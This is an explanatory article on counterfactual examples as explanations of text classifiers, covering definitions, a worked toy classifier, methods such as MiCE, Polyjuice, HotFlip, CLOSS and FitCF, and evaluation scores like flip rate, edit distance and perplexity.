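# Counterfactual examples as explanations of text classifiers: human-grounded and functionally-grounded evaluation

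## What a counterfactual text is, and two ways to judge it

A counterfactual example explains a text classifier's decision with a second text, almost identical to the first, that the classifier labels differently. A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, or favourable or unfavourable for a review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are too large for anyone to find the reason for a label by inspecting their internals. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, set out to explain a network with 110 million adjustable numbers, which is small by today's standards. Someone who wants to know why this network labelled a review negative can change a word or two and see whether the label changes.

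Each text has a predicted label, which the classifier gives it, and a gold label, which a competent human reader gives it and which datasets usually record alongside the text. The two can differ, but a good classifier's predictions mostly match the gold labels. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a film-review classifier that matched the gold label on 95.9% of test reviews. An explanation of the classifier concerns the predicted label, even when that label is wrong.

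Researchers broadly judge counterfactual explanations either by what they do for the people who read them or by how accurately they reflect the classifier. They usually call the first approach human-grounded evaluation and the second functionally-grounded evaluation, though the second term originally meant something else.

### The closest text with a different label

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea into the debate on automated decisions with the example of a loan. A bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. The applicant learns how the decision depends on facts outside the program, which they can check, dispute or perhaps change, without learning how the program works inside. Wachter and colleagues borrowed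 the notion of the "closest possible world" from philosophy, so their ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible.

For text classifiers, McAleese and Keane write this as an optimisation problem:

argmin over x′ of d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original text and f is the classifier whose decision needs explaining. A different model may write the edited text. The label y′ differs from the one f gives to x. The distance d might be the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn x into x′. The formula gives the text closest to x among all texts that f labels y′. If f labels "I loved the movie" positive and "I hated the movie" negative, the pair shows that changing the verb changes the label.

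Why insist on the nearest? Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives a reason from the loan case. Suppose the bank shows a rejected woman an alternative applicant who would have got the loan, and who is also a man. If the change of gender made no difference to the program, she will still take it for a cause. An edit that goes further than it must is enough to change the decision, but some of its parts may be idle, and the reader cannot tell which. (Several texts can tie for nearest.)

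Nobody can search all possible texts. MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, blanks out the words the classifier's output is most sensitive to, has a second neural network fill the gaps, and stops at an edit that changes the label. They acknowledge that part of such an edit might have been enough. "Minimal" in this literature usually means short rather than provably shortest. The shortest edit is also not always the most useful. Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often inform people better than the single closest one.

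### Why explanations by contrast appeal to people

Much of the enthusiasm for counterfactuals rests on Miller's (2017) survey of philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its central finding is that people who ask why P happened usually want to know why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. For example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but a poor answer to why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would be a reason to do either.

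A contrastive explanation is also easier to give. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", one only has to mention the six legs, whereas a full explanation would have to cover everything that makes an arthropod a beetle. People do not expect a full explanation. On Miller's reading of the evidence, they pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number and treat those as the explanation.

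An edited text fits this pattern well because it fixes the foil, which is the other label, and singles out a few words. Ross and colleagues give an example in which the same question and answer get two different explanations, one for each foil. The question is "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", and the right answer is the drawer. Deleting "not" makes the bed the right answer, which explains why it wasn't before. To explain why the answer isn't the laundry hamper, the edit replaces "clean" with "dirty".

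The terms "foil" and "counterfactual" are not used consistently. Miller uses "foil" for the outcome that did not happen and "counterfactual" for the altered cause. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, treats "foil" as the social scientists' word for a counterfactual example, which merges the two. This does little harm when there are only two labels, because ruling out one leaves the other. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) makes the same observation about contrastive and counterfactual explanations in general. With more labels, as in the pillow case question, which words matter depends on the choice of foil.

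Miller's evidence comes from people explaining things to each other, so it is only a reason to expect that contrasts will help people understand a classifier. Madsen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this assumption for adversarial examples, which are closely related to counterfactuals, and suspected that researchers took it for granted.

### A toy classifier and three edits

A simple classifier of film reviews, small enough to work out by hand, can illustrate the remaining distinctions. Every text starts with a score of +2, and certain words have weights that are added to it: "sequel" −3, "dull" −1, "gripping" +0.5 and "film" 0. The label is positive if the total is positive and negative if the total is negative. The weight for "sequel" could come from training data with many reviews by people who disliked sequels.

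The review to explain is "a dull sequel". Three edits of it are worth comparing.

| Text | Score | Predicted label | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "a dull sequel" | 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 | negative | negative |
| Edit A: "a dull film" | 2 − 1 + 0 = +1 | positive | negative |
| Edit B: "a gripping sequel" | 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5 | negative | positive |
| Edit C: "a gripping film" | 2 + 0.5 + 0 = +2.5 | positive | positive |

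A human reader sees the review as negative because of the word "dull", but the classifier gives "sequel" three times as much weight. Edit A removes "sequel", which flips the predicted label, though any reader would still see a negative review. Edit B removes "dull", which changes the reader's judgment but not the predicted label. Edit C changes both words and flips both the predicted label and the reader's judgment.

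If d counts changed words, the formula selects edit A, at a distance of one. Edit C also gets the new label, but at a distance of two, and its change from "dull" to "gripping" is unnecessary in the way that worried Freiesleben. Edit B fails the condition on f, so it is not a counterfactual of this classifier. Deleting "sequel" leaves "a dull", which also scores +1 at a distance of one, because the definition does not require grammatical English. That is why McAleese and Keane list plausibility, meaning that the text is realistic and of the kind the classifier normally receives, as a separate desirable property alongside the change of label and the small size of the edit.

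Ross and colleagues found a real example of an edit like Edit A. Their film review classifier gave a positive label to a warm review that praised the acting and ended with the rating 7/10. MiCE changed only the rating, to 4/10, and the label turned negative even though the text was still full of praise. To check whether this was an isolated case, they took the 902 reviews in which MiCE had needed only very small edits and looked for words it removed or inserted more often than their ordinary frequency would predict. The results showed that the classifier tended to rely on numerical ratings. "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" were among the top removals when MiCE changed the label to negative, and "4/10" was among the top removals when it changed the label to positive.

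### Adversarial examples and contrast sets

Some researchers would call edit A an adversarial example rather than a counterfactual, because it is a small change to the input that alters the predicted label but not the gold label. Madsen and colleagues require a counterfactual to have a different gold label from the original, and an adversarial example to have the same one. This condition keeps work on explanation apart from work on fooling classifiers, and ensures that the edited text reads as a real opposite. Madsen and colleagues cite the MiCE paper for the condition, but that paper does not impose it. Ross and colleagues define MiCE's edits by the predicted label alone, and remark in a footnote that these need not resemble human edits designed to change the gold label.

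Counterfactual and adversarial examples are easy to confuse because explainers and attackers can solve the same mathematical problem, which is to find an x′ that minimizes the distance to x plus a penalty for missing the desired label. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that the two kinds of example are formally equivalent. In their view, the difference is whether the altered features mean something to a person, as a changed income does but a scatter of changed pixels does not.

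Freiesleben answers with a thought experiment about a classifier that never errs. It still has counterfactuals, because some nearby input belongs to another class, but it has no adversarial examples, because it never misclassifies anything. The two concepts therefore differ in how the prediction relates to the gold label. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. The argument seems sound, and it allows a text to be both. Edit A is both, because it is the nearest text with a different predicted label and is also misclassified. Browne and Swift's own test gives a similar result for text, since the changed feature is a word that any reader understands.

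For explaining a classifier, the definition by predicted label is better. Requiring the gold label to change would exclude edit A, the only one of the three edits that isolates what the toy classifier responds to. Wachter and colleagues made the same point earlier about beliefs. A man may trust a woman because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" then explains his belief correctly, even if the belief is silly. Whether the gold label changes is still worth measuring, but it should not be a requirement for a counterfactual.

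To build contrast sets, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small changes to test texts that would typically change the gold label. In one film review, a comedy that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience becomes one that creates a deep connection. The experts did not consult a model while editing, so that they would not tailor the changes to its quirks. A classifier passes only if it labels every text in the set correctly, and accuracy on the edited texts fell by up to 25% in some of the ten datasets. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets.

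Edits B and C would both suit a contrast set for "a dull sequel". Edit B would expose an error in the toy classifier, but it would not show which change makes the label flip. Madsen and colleagues conclude that texts written without the model cannot explain the model. That is a little too strong, because running the classifier on such a text always reveals something about the classifier. Still, human editors and classifiers tend to rely on different words. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human edits on 76 reviews where both had flipped the predicted label. MiCE changed only about 30% of the original words that the humans changed. They took this to mean that one text can have several informative counterfactuals, and the figure alone does not show that either set is better.

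### Three levels of evaluation, and a term that changed its meaning

The terms "human-grounded" and "functionally-grounded" come from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers judged explanations largely on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, ordered by how closely each resembles real use.

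Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation by having real people use it on the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the experimenter compares their results with those achieved using human-written explanations. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. Madsen and colleagues report that language-processing researchers rarely attempt it.

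Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so lay participants can take the place of experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and say what change to the input would produce a different output. For the toy classifier, "take out the word 'sequel'" would be a correct answer.

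Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as sparsity (how few elements an explanation contains), and computes it. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that this evaluation suits proxies that experiments with people have already validated, a condition later users have often overlooked. They add that it may also be suitable when an explanation method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Their definition does not include faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model responds to.

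Four years later, the survey by Madsen and colleagues used the three terms, crediting Doshi-Velez and Kim, but explained them by two needs: explanations should be useful to humans (human-grounded) and should accurately reflect the model (functionally-grounded). This second need had become the whole definition of functionally-grounded evaluation, which they say is "more commonly known as *faithfulness*". Shortly before the survey, the overview *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) still used the term in its older sense, for evaluation without human subjects.

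The meaning probably shifted because researchers usually test faithfulness by computation, with no participants, so most faithfulness tests were already functionally-grounded in the 2017 sense. But not every test that is functionally-grounded in that sense measures faithfulness, and the survey overlooks this. It credits Ross and colleagues with validating that the sensitivity scores used to guide MiCE are functionally-grounded, because the scores led to smaller edits and more fluent text than blanking out random words did. On film reviews, MiCE changed about 17% of the words, against 26% with random blanks. Smaller edits are some evidence that the scores find words the classifier depends on. Greater fluency is not evidence of this, so it counts as functionally-grounded in the 2017 sense, as a computed proxy, but hardly in the 2021 sense.

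### Who judges, and what they judge

The terms "human-grounded" and "functionally-grounded" mix two separate questions. One is whether people judge the explanation or a computation does. The other is whether the explanation is judged on its accuracy about the classifier or on how good it is for a reader, as a piece of text or as an explanation. Every combination of answers occurs in practice.

| | Accuracy about the classifier | Quality for a reader |
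|---|---|---|
| **Computation** | flip rate | perplexity |
| **People** | prediction test | satisfaction rating |

Flip rate is the share of edited texts that receive a different predicted label. For edits A, B and C, it is two out of three. It is calculated without human readers and depends entirely on the classifier being explained. It shows little beyond whether the label changed, so A and C count equally even though half of C's change is unnecessary for the flip.

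Perplexity also needs no participants, but researchers use it to score the other quality, fluency. It measures how improbable the words of a text are, on average, under a language model. The fragment "a dull" should have a higher, and so worse, perplexity than "a dull film". The calculation doesn't use the classifier being explained, so changing the weight of "sequel" from −3 to +3 would not change the perplexity of any edit.

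To measure satisfaction, the experimenter shows people the original beside the edit and asks them to rate how satisfying the explanation is, perhaps from one to five. Many would probably prefer edit C to edit A, because replacing "dull" with "gripping" fits their own idea of what makes a review good. They can answer without knowing anything about the classifier's weights, so a high rating does not show that the explanation is true. Miller notes that someone explaining to win trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true cause.

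Prediction tests also rely on people, but compare their answers with the classifier's output. Suppose one participant has seen "a dull sequel" turn into edit A, and another has seen it turn into edit C. Both must then predict the label of "a gripping sequel". The first has reason to think "sequel" makes the label negative and to answer "negative", which is correct. The second may well think "gripping" makes it positive and answer "positive", which is wrong by half a point. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well someone who has seen explanations can predict the model's output. A poor result could mean that the explanation was inaccurate, or that it was accurate but hard to use.

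Doshi-Velez and Kim use "functionally-grounded" for the top row of the table, while Madsen and colleagues use it for roughly the left-hand column. A claim that a method does well on functionally-grounded evaluation can therefore mean that its counterfactuals are fluent, short, or faithful to the classifier, depending on the score used. Researchers most often leave the bottom row empty. For example, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which examines language models that write counterfactuals for their own decisions, relies on computed scores such as faithfulness and edit size, and acknowledges that these may miss how understandable or useful the explanations are to people.

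## How much the classifier guides the writing of the counterfactual

Writing a counterfactual text means choosing which words to change and what to replace them with. The classifier being explained can guide both choices, one or neither. This matters for faithfulness, because readers and classifiers tend to rely on different words.

### Deleting words until the label flips

Martens and Provost developed an early method for document classifiers in 2014 that requires no writing. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, describe it as identifying a minimal set of words whose removal reverses the prediction. The search procedure, SEDC, works on the most influential words. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a later variant that first ranks the words by SHAP, which scores each word's importance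 by hiding many different combinations of words and averaging the effect on the classifier's output.

For the toy classifier and "a dull sequel", such a search would try "sequel" first and stop there, because removing that word flips the label. The classifier's output determines every step, and the method needs no access to the classifier's internals.

Deletion can't always change the label, though. The toy classifier labels "a dull film" positive, with a score of +1. No deletion can make that text negative, but inserting "sequel" can, so a deletion method would miss this simple explanation. Deletion also often leaves a sentence ungrammatical, and a classifier trained on whole sentences may react to the broken grammar rather than to the missing word.

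### Edits by people and by prompted language models

People can write fluent edits that add words as well as remove them. According to Wang, Qiu and colleagues, editors are usually told to change as little as possible, keep the text grammatical and vary the kinds of change, and other annotators then check the results. One team reported that writing and checking a single text took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80.

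Human editors also overlook possibilities. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "It is great for kids", for which an editor may think of "not great" but miss "great for no one". Editors usually work without the classifier, but they can use one. Wu and colleagues had two graduate students look for surprising edits with access to a classifier, and the students needed 1.5 to 2 hours to cover 20 texts.

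A large language model can do the same job from a written instruction. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) proposed two versions of this, called FIZLE. In the naive version, as McAleese and Keane explain, the system message simply instructs a model such as GPT-4 to write a counterfactual. In the guided version, the language model first identifies the important words in the text, then writes the counterfactual with those words in its prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the naive version flipped more labels, while the guided version stayed closer to the original text.

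The language model picks the words itself, although "guided" suggests that the classifier does the guiding. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FitCF*, checked the language model's choices on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. For 64.5% of the articles, the list from a small model, Llama3-8B, included words that did not occur in the article. A stronger model would probably do this less often, but its list would still reflect which words matter to the language model, not to the classifier. A capable language model asked to make "a dull sequel" positive might well replace only "dull", producing edit B, which the toy classifier still labels negative.

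### Polyjuice: writing first, selecting afterwards

Polyjuice, Wu and colleagues' system, also generates counterfactuals without using the classifier. But it produces many versions of a text, and the classifier's output determines which ones the reader sees.

Wu and colleagues use GPT-2, an early language model, to write the counterfactuals, after training it further on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Some of the pairs came from human edits, including the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. Each training example has a code for the kind of change, such as negation, insertion or a change of quantity. A user can ask for a particular kind of change, mark with a blank where it should go, or leave both to the system. A filter removes texts to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than to the original. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023) object in *TIGTEC* that this training needs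 ready-made counterfactual pairs, which do not exist for every classification task.

Wu and colleagues meant the selected texts to accompany SHAP scores, so they looked for edits whose effect the scores would not lead a reader to expect. For each word t of the original text, they treat the SHAP score s(t) as the expected change in the classifier's probability. They compare it with an observed change, D(t):

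D(t) = [ s(t) + Σ |p(x) − p(x′)| / e(x′) ] / ( |G(t)| + 1 )

G(t) is the set of edited texts x′ that alter the word t, and the sum is over this set. p is the classifier's probability for a text, and e(x′) is the number of original words the edit alters, so an edit to two words counts half for each. Including s(t) in the average keeps a single odd edit from dominating it.

Suppose a word has a SHAP score of 0.02. One edit changes only that word and shifts the probability by 0.6, and another changes that word and a second one and shifts it by 0.4. Then D(t) is (0.02 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.27, so the word matters far more than its SHAP score indicated.

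The system picks the word whose observed change in prediction most exceeds its SHAP score. Among the edits to that word, it shows the one whose shift in probability most exceeds the sum of the SHAP scores of all the words changed. It also picks the word whose observed change falls furthest below its SHAP score, and shows an edit to that word that barely affects the prediction.

One of their examples uses a classifier that predicts whether two questions have the same meaning. It labelled "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" as duplicates, with 98.2% confidence. SHAP gave "friend" little weight, yet changing it to "woman" in the second question flipped the label. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" did not flip the label, even though SHAP gave "in depression" a lot of weight. The second edit corrects a false impression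 that the SHAP scores might give, although it is not a counterfactual.

### Whether selection is enough

Madsen and colleagues call it "somewhat questionable" whether Polyjuice is functionally-grounded, because the classifier only filters the text after it is written. One could reply that filtering still ties the text to the classifier, since a classifier with different weights would select different counterfactuals.

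The reply is somewhat persuasive. If a generator ignored the classifier but wrote every possible text, choosing the closest one with the desired label would exactly solve the optimisation problem that defines a counterfactual. Writing without the classifier is therefore not a defect in itself. MiCE, which Madsen and colleagues regard as more closely tied to the classifier, also generates many candidates and discards most of them.

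A real pool of candidates is small, however, and selection can only return texts that the generator wrote. If the pool for "a dull sequel" contains only edits B and C, C is the only counterfactual available, and the reader cannot tell that "sequel" alone was responsible. Polyjuice's pool has known weaknesses. In a pilot study on two tasks, randomly chosen Polyjuice texts seemed no more useful for training a classifier than the same amount of ordinary data. Wu and colleagues suspected that the system lacked the subject knowledge to find the critical changes. They also noticed that in some contexts it produces negative words slightly more often than positive ones.

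The selection rule causes a separate problem because it favors surprising edits, whose effects differ from what the SHAP scores suggest, and passes over edits that confirm those scores. In the toy classifier, a word's importance is the size of its weight. Edit A shifts the score by 3, exactly what the weight of "sequel" predicts, so its surprise value is zero. Edit B shifts the score by 1.5, where the weight of "dull" predicts 1. If the rule used these scores instead of probabilities, it would rank edit B above edit A, although only A flips the label. This makes sense for readers who also have the SHAP scores, as Wu and colleagues intended. Without those scores, the selected texts would give a one-sided picture of the classifier.

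Each selected text, together with its predicted label, is still a true fact about the classifier. The limited pool and the selection rule are good reasons to doubt that these facts add up to a faithful explanation. The classifier's role as a mere filter is a weaker reason.

### MiCE: using the classifier to choose where to edit

In MiCE, the classifier helps to choose which words to change as well as to judge the result. Ross and colleagues first train an editor, starting from T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. The classifier is a neural network, which represents each word as a list of numbers. For every training text, MiCE calculates the gradient, which measures how much small changes in those numbers would change the classifier's score for the text's label. MiCE then blanks out the words with the largest gradients, between 20% and 55% of the text, and puts the label in front.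 The editor learns to restore the missing words, and so learns which words go with which label.

To explain a decision, MiCE works as follows:

1. It blanks out the words of the new text with the largest gradients and puts the desired label in front, for example "negative" for a review that the classifier labelled positive.
2. The editor fills the gaps to suit that label. It does this 15 times, with some randomness, and the classifier scores each version.
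3. A binary search looks for the smallest amount of blanking that works. It tries four amounts between 0% and 55% of the text, going lower after a success and higher after a failure.
4. If no version flips the label, the three that came closest go into another round, up to a maximum of three rounds.
5. The search stops once the classifier gives an edited text the desired label.

After the first round, each further round involves 180 candidate texts, and a film review takes about 15 seconds on average.

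The label in front of the text strongly affects how many words MiCE changes. On film reviews, MiCE changed 17.3% of the words when it used labels in both training and editing, and 36.9% when it used them in neither. The training labels can be gold labels or the classifier's own predictions. Predicted labels give the classifier more influence on the new words, because the editor learns which words go with the classifier's decisions instead of what people consider positive or negative. The results were similar with both kinds of label, as expected when the classifier rarely disagrees with the gold label.

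### What the comparison with random gaps shows

To find out whether the gradients helped, Ross and colleagues also trained editors on randomly chosen gaps. These are the results with predicted labels:

| Task | Flip rate, gradient gaps | Flip rate, random gaps | Words changed, gradient gaps | Words changed, random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 96.8% | 26.1% | 37.8% |
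| Reading comprehension | 91.5% | 79.9% | 33.1% | 44.0% |

For film reviews, the size of the edits is more informative than the flip rate, because a search that keeps trying will nearly always find an edit that flips the label. Even an editor with no special training flipped 99.5% of the labels, though it changed 36% of the words. Using gradients to place the gaps led to smaller edits on all three tasks.

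Even so, the comparison supports the use of gradients less strongly than Madsen and colleagues suggest. Ross and colleagues describe the random variant as a change to how the editor is trained, and in describing the editing stage they mention only gaps chosen by gradient. If both variants used gradients to choose the gaps during editing, the comparison is between two ways of training an editor. The editor trained on gaps chosen by gradient would then have an advantage simply because it fills the same kind of gap during editing.

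If the random variant instead used random gaps throughout, it would still be easy to beat. Many words in a review, such as "the" and "of", express no opinion, so any method that finds the opinionated words should do better than random gaps. A ready-made list of opinionated words might have worked as well, and so might gradients from a different classifier. Ross and colleagues report no comparison with either, so their result does not show that the gaps reflect this classifier in particular.

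The search also took too much computation for Ross and colleagues to rule out unnecessary changes within an edit. A partial check that undoes each change in turn and reruns the classifier would take little computation. If the classifier still predicts the new label, that change was not needed.

### Computing the new words from gradients

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip in 2018 to attack classifiers. It uses gradients to choose the new word as well as its place. Madsen and colleagues give the central approximation, in which L is the classifier's error on the original label:

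change in L from replacing v with w at position t ≈ ∂L/∂x(t, w) − ∂L/∂x(t, v)

Here x(t, w) is the network input that indicates whether word w is at position t. Calculating the gradients once gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position. Testing each replacement directly would take a separate run of the classifier, or about 1.5 million runs for a 50-word text and a 30,000-word vocabulary. Madsen and colleagues warn that HotFlip changes words one at a time, so it can miss effects that need two changes together, such as a double negative.

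The formula does not favour readable English. In the toy classifier, replacing "sequel" with "gripping" raises the score more than any other single replacement, but it gives "a dull gripping". As an attack method, HotFlip allows only replacements with a similar meaning, so that the gold label stays the same. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, dropped this restriction when they adapted HotFlip to write counterfactuals.

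Their own method, CLOSS, combines gradients with a language model. It begins by treating the numbers that represent each word as adjustable, and changes them step by step to minimise

error(M(E′), y′) + Σ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

M is the classifier, E′ the adjusted representation of the whole text and y′ the desired label. The sum is the total distance that the words' representations have moved from the originals, so most representations barely change. The adjusted representations usually match no actual word. To turn them back into words, Pope and Fern feed the results of 30 successive steps into the classifier's text-processing layers, followed by a language-model layer that they retrained to work with those layers. This yields 30 candidate words for each position.

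CLOSS then keeps only the positions to which the classifier is most sensitive and estimates how useful each candidate is in combination with others. It uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that measures what a player adds to a team. CLOSS tries random combinations of replacements and records how much each combination shifts the classifier's output. A candidate's value is the average shift for combinations that include it minus the average for those that do not. Each run tests many candidates at once, so about 300 runs are enough with the default settings, however long the text is. Finally, a search adds the most valuable replacements one by one and stops as soon as the classifier's prediction flips.

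In CLOSS, the classifier therefore influences the candidate words, their ranking and the stopping point. In Pope and Fern's tests, the resulting texts were much more natural than HotFlip's. But CLOSS can only replace words, whereas MiCE can also insert and delete them. All three gradient methods need access to the classifier's internals, so they can't explain a classifier that a company offers only as an online service. Deletion and Polyjuice's selection can work with only the classifier's outputs.

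Gradients can also steer a language model while it writes by adjusting its internal states towards the desired label. Bhan and colleagues describe an approach in which these gradients come from the classifier being explained. Wang, Qiu and colleagues point out that such methods offer little control over which words change and may make large edits.

A counterfactual can also be a poor explanation when the classifier closely guides its writing. A search that follows the gradients may end in strange text on which the classifier behaves unusually. Ross and colleagues wanted fluent edits partly so that a change in the prediction would not merely reflect text unlike anything people write.

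### Steering a large language model with importance scores

More recent work tries to combine the fluency of large language models with information from inside a classifier. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues' method, ZeroCF, adapts FIZLE's guided version. Instead of letting the language model choose the words, they use BERT, a smaller network that they trained to classify the texts, to select them. They score each word's importance to BERT's prediction with one of four techniques, including gradients and SHAP. The language model then receives the text, BERT's label and the most important words, and writes a counterfactual.

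FitCF adds worked examples to the prompt. It groups the dataset by similarity, takes typical texts from each group and has ZeroCF write counterfactuals for them. BERT labels the counterfactuals, and FitCF discards any that don't flip BERT's label. The remaining pairs of texts and counterfactuals show the language model what to do with a new text and its important words.

It is unclear which model the finished texts explain. BERT supplies the important words and checks the examples, but for the final flip rate, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues count a flip when the language model that wrote the text gives it a new label. A high flip rate therefore shows that the language model's labels are consistent with its own edits, but not that BERT's label changed or that the words important to BERT affect the language model's labels.

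BERT's words also made little difference in most cases. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues removed them from FitCF in a test with Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of their language models. On AG News, removing words chosen with simple gradients lowered the flip rate from 77% to 41.5%, but with the other three techniques the rate fell by only 2 to 4.5 percentage points. On short film reviews, it never fell by more than 2.5 points. Halving the number of worked examples did more damage on AG News, lowering the flip rate by about 25 points or more with every technique.

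They also report that techniques with more faithful importance scores tended to produce better counterfactuals, and that the two rankings matched perfectly in one case. But each ranking contained only the four techniques, and two random orderings of four items match perfectly once in 24 times. The analysis covered three measures of faithfulness on two datasets, so one perfect match could have arisen by chance. Counting how often the counterfactuals flip BERT's label would test more directly whether they explain BERT. This would take little extra work, because FitCF already runs BERT on the worked examples.

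## Label flips, edit size and fluency scores

Methods for writing counterfactuals differ in how they balance changing the label, keeping the edit small and producing readable text. Researchers compare them by scoring hundreds or thousands of edited texts. For years they used different datasets, scores and comparison methods, so *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) proposed a common benchmark. Its scores include flip rate, edit distance and perplexity, which were already common, and change in probability, which was new. Of these four, only flip rate and change in probability depend on the classifier being explained.

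### The formulas, and their values for edits A, B and C

The formula for flip rate is:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(x′ᵢ)]

N is the number of texts, f the classifier, xᵢ an original text and x′ᵢ its edited version. The bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they are the same.

With more than two labels, this formula counts a change to any other label, whereas Ross and colleagues counted only changes to the desired label. Someone who asks why an article was labeled "sports" rather than "business" learns little from an edit that changes the label to "science". *Macro* (2026), a study of multilingual counterfactuals, reports both rates. In one test on English texts, 56.6% of the edits changed the label and 38.4% produced the desired one.

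The change in probability, ΔP, measures how far the edit moves the classifier towards the desired label y′:

ΔP = (1/N) Σ [P(y′ᵢ | x′ᵢ) − P(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)]

P(y′ | x) is the probability the classifier assigns to label y′ for text x. Nguyen and colleagues added this score because flip rate scores a near miss the same as a complete failure.

Edit distance is usually the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other:

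distance = (1/N) Σ lev(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

The units are words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Ross and colleagues divide the distance by the number of words in the original to make long and short texts comparable. McAleese and Keane convert the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, where 1 means nothing changed.

Perplexity scores a single edited text of n tokens, z₁ to zₙ:

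perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(zⱼ | z₁ … zⱼ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that a language model, usually GPT-2, assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

The toy classifier produces scores, so computing ΔP requires converting them to probabilities. The usual choice is the logistic function, P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, so the label still changes at the same score. The original, "a dull sequel", scores −2 and has a 0.12 probability of being positive.

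| Edit | Score | P(positive) | Label flips? | ΔP | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "a dull film" | +1 | 0.73 | yes | 0.61 | 1 |
| B: "a gripping sequel" | −0.5 | 0.38 | no | 0.26 | 1 |
| C: "a gripping film" | +2.5 | 0.92 | yes | 0.80 | 2 |

The three edits have a flip rate of 67%, an average ΔP of 0.56 and an average distance of 1.33 words. Edit B does not count as a flip, but it noticeably changes the classifier's output, which ΔP measures. A higher ΔP is not always a sign of a better explanation, however. ΔP is highest for edit C, whose second change was unnecessary, while a search for the closest counterfactual keeps ΔP low because it stops just past the point where the label changes.

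### CEval: four methods against human editors

Nguyen and colleagues used 488 film reviews for which two sets of human edits already existed, one by Gardner and colleagues' experts and one by crowd workers. The explained classifier was a version of BERT that labelled 89% of reviews correctly. Nguyen and colleagues compared the human edits with the output of four automatic methods:

- MiCE, which consults the classifier throughout its search.
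- GBDA, an attack method that also uses the classifier's gradients but tries to keep the text natural.
- The method from *CREST* (2023), which trains a separate network to choose the words to replace and checks the new label with a model of its own.
- LLaMA-2, an open language model from 2023, which received a simple prompt with one worked example and had no access to the classifier.

GPT-3.5 graded the grammar, cohesiveness and fluency of each text from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average of the three grades.

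| Film reviews | MiCE | GBDA | CREST | LLaMA-2 | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 100% | 97% | 71% | 70% | 81% | 85% |
| ΔP | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Distance (tokens) | 38.5 | 46.1 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
| Perplexity | 62.1 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 56.2 | 52.4 |
| Text quality (of 5) | 2.77 | 2.30 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.93 |

No method did best on every score. MiCE and CREST, which used the classifier, flipped nearly all the labels but produced worse text than people or LLaMA-2 did. In the shortest review, people and LLaMA-2 rewrote the phrase "screwed up" to fit the new positive label, while MiCE and CREST left it unchanged.

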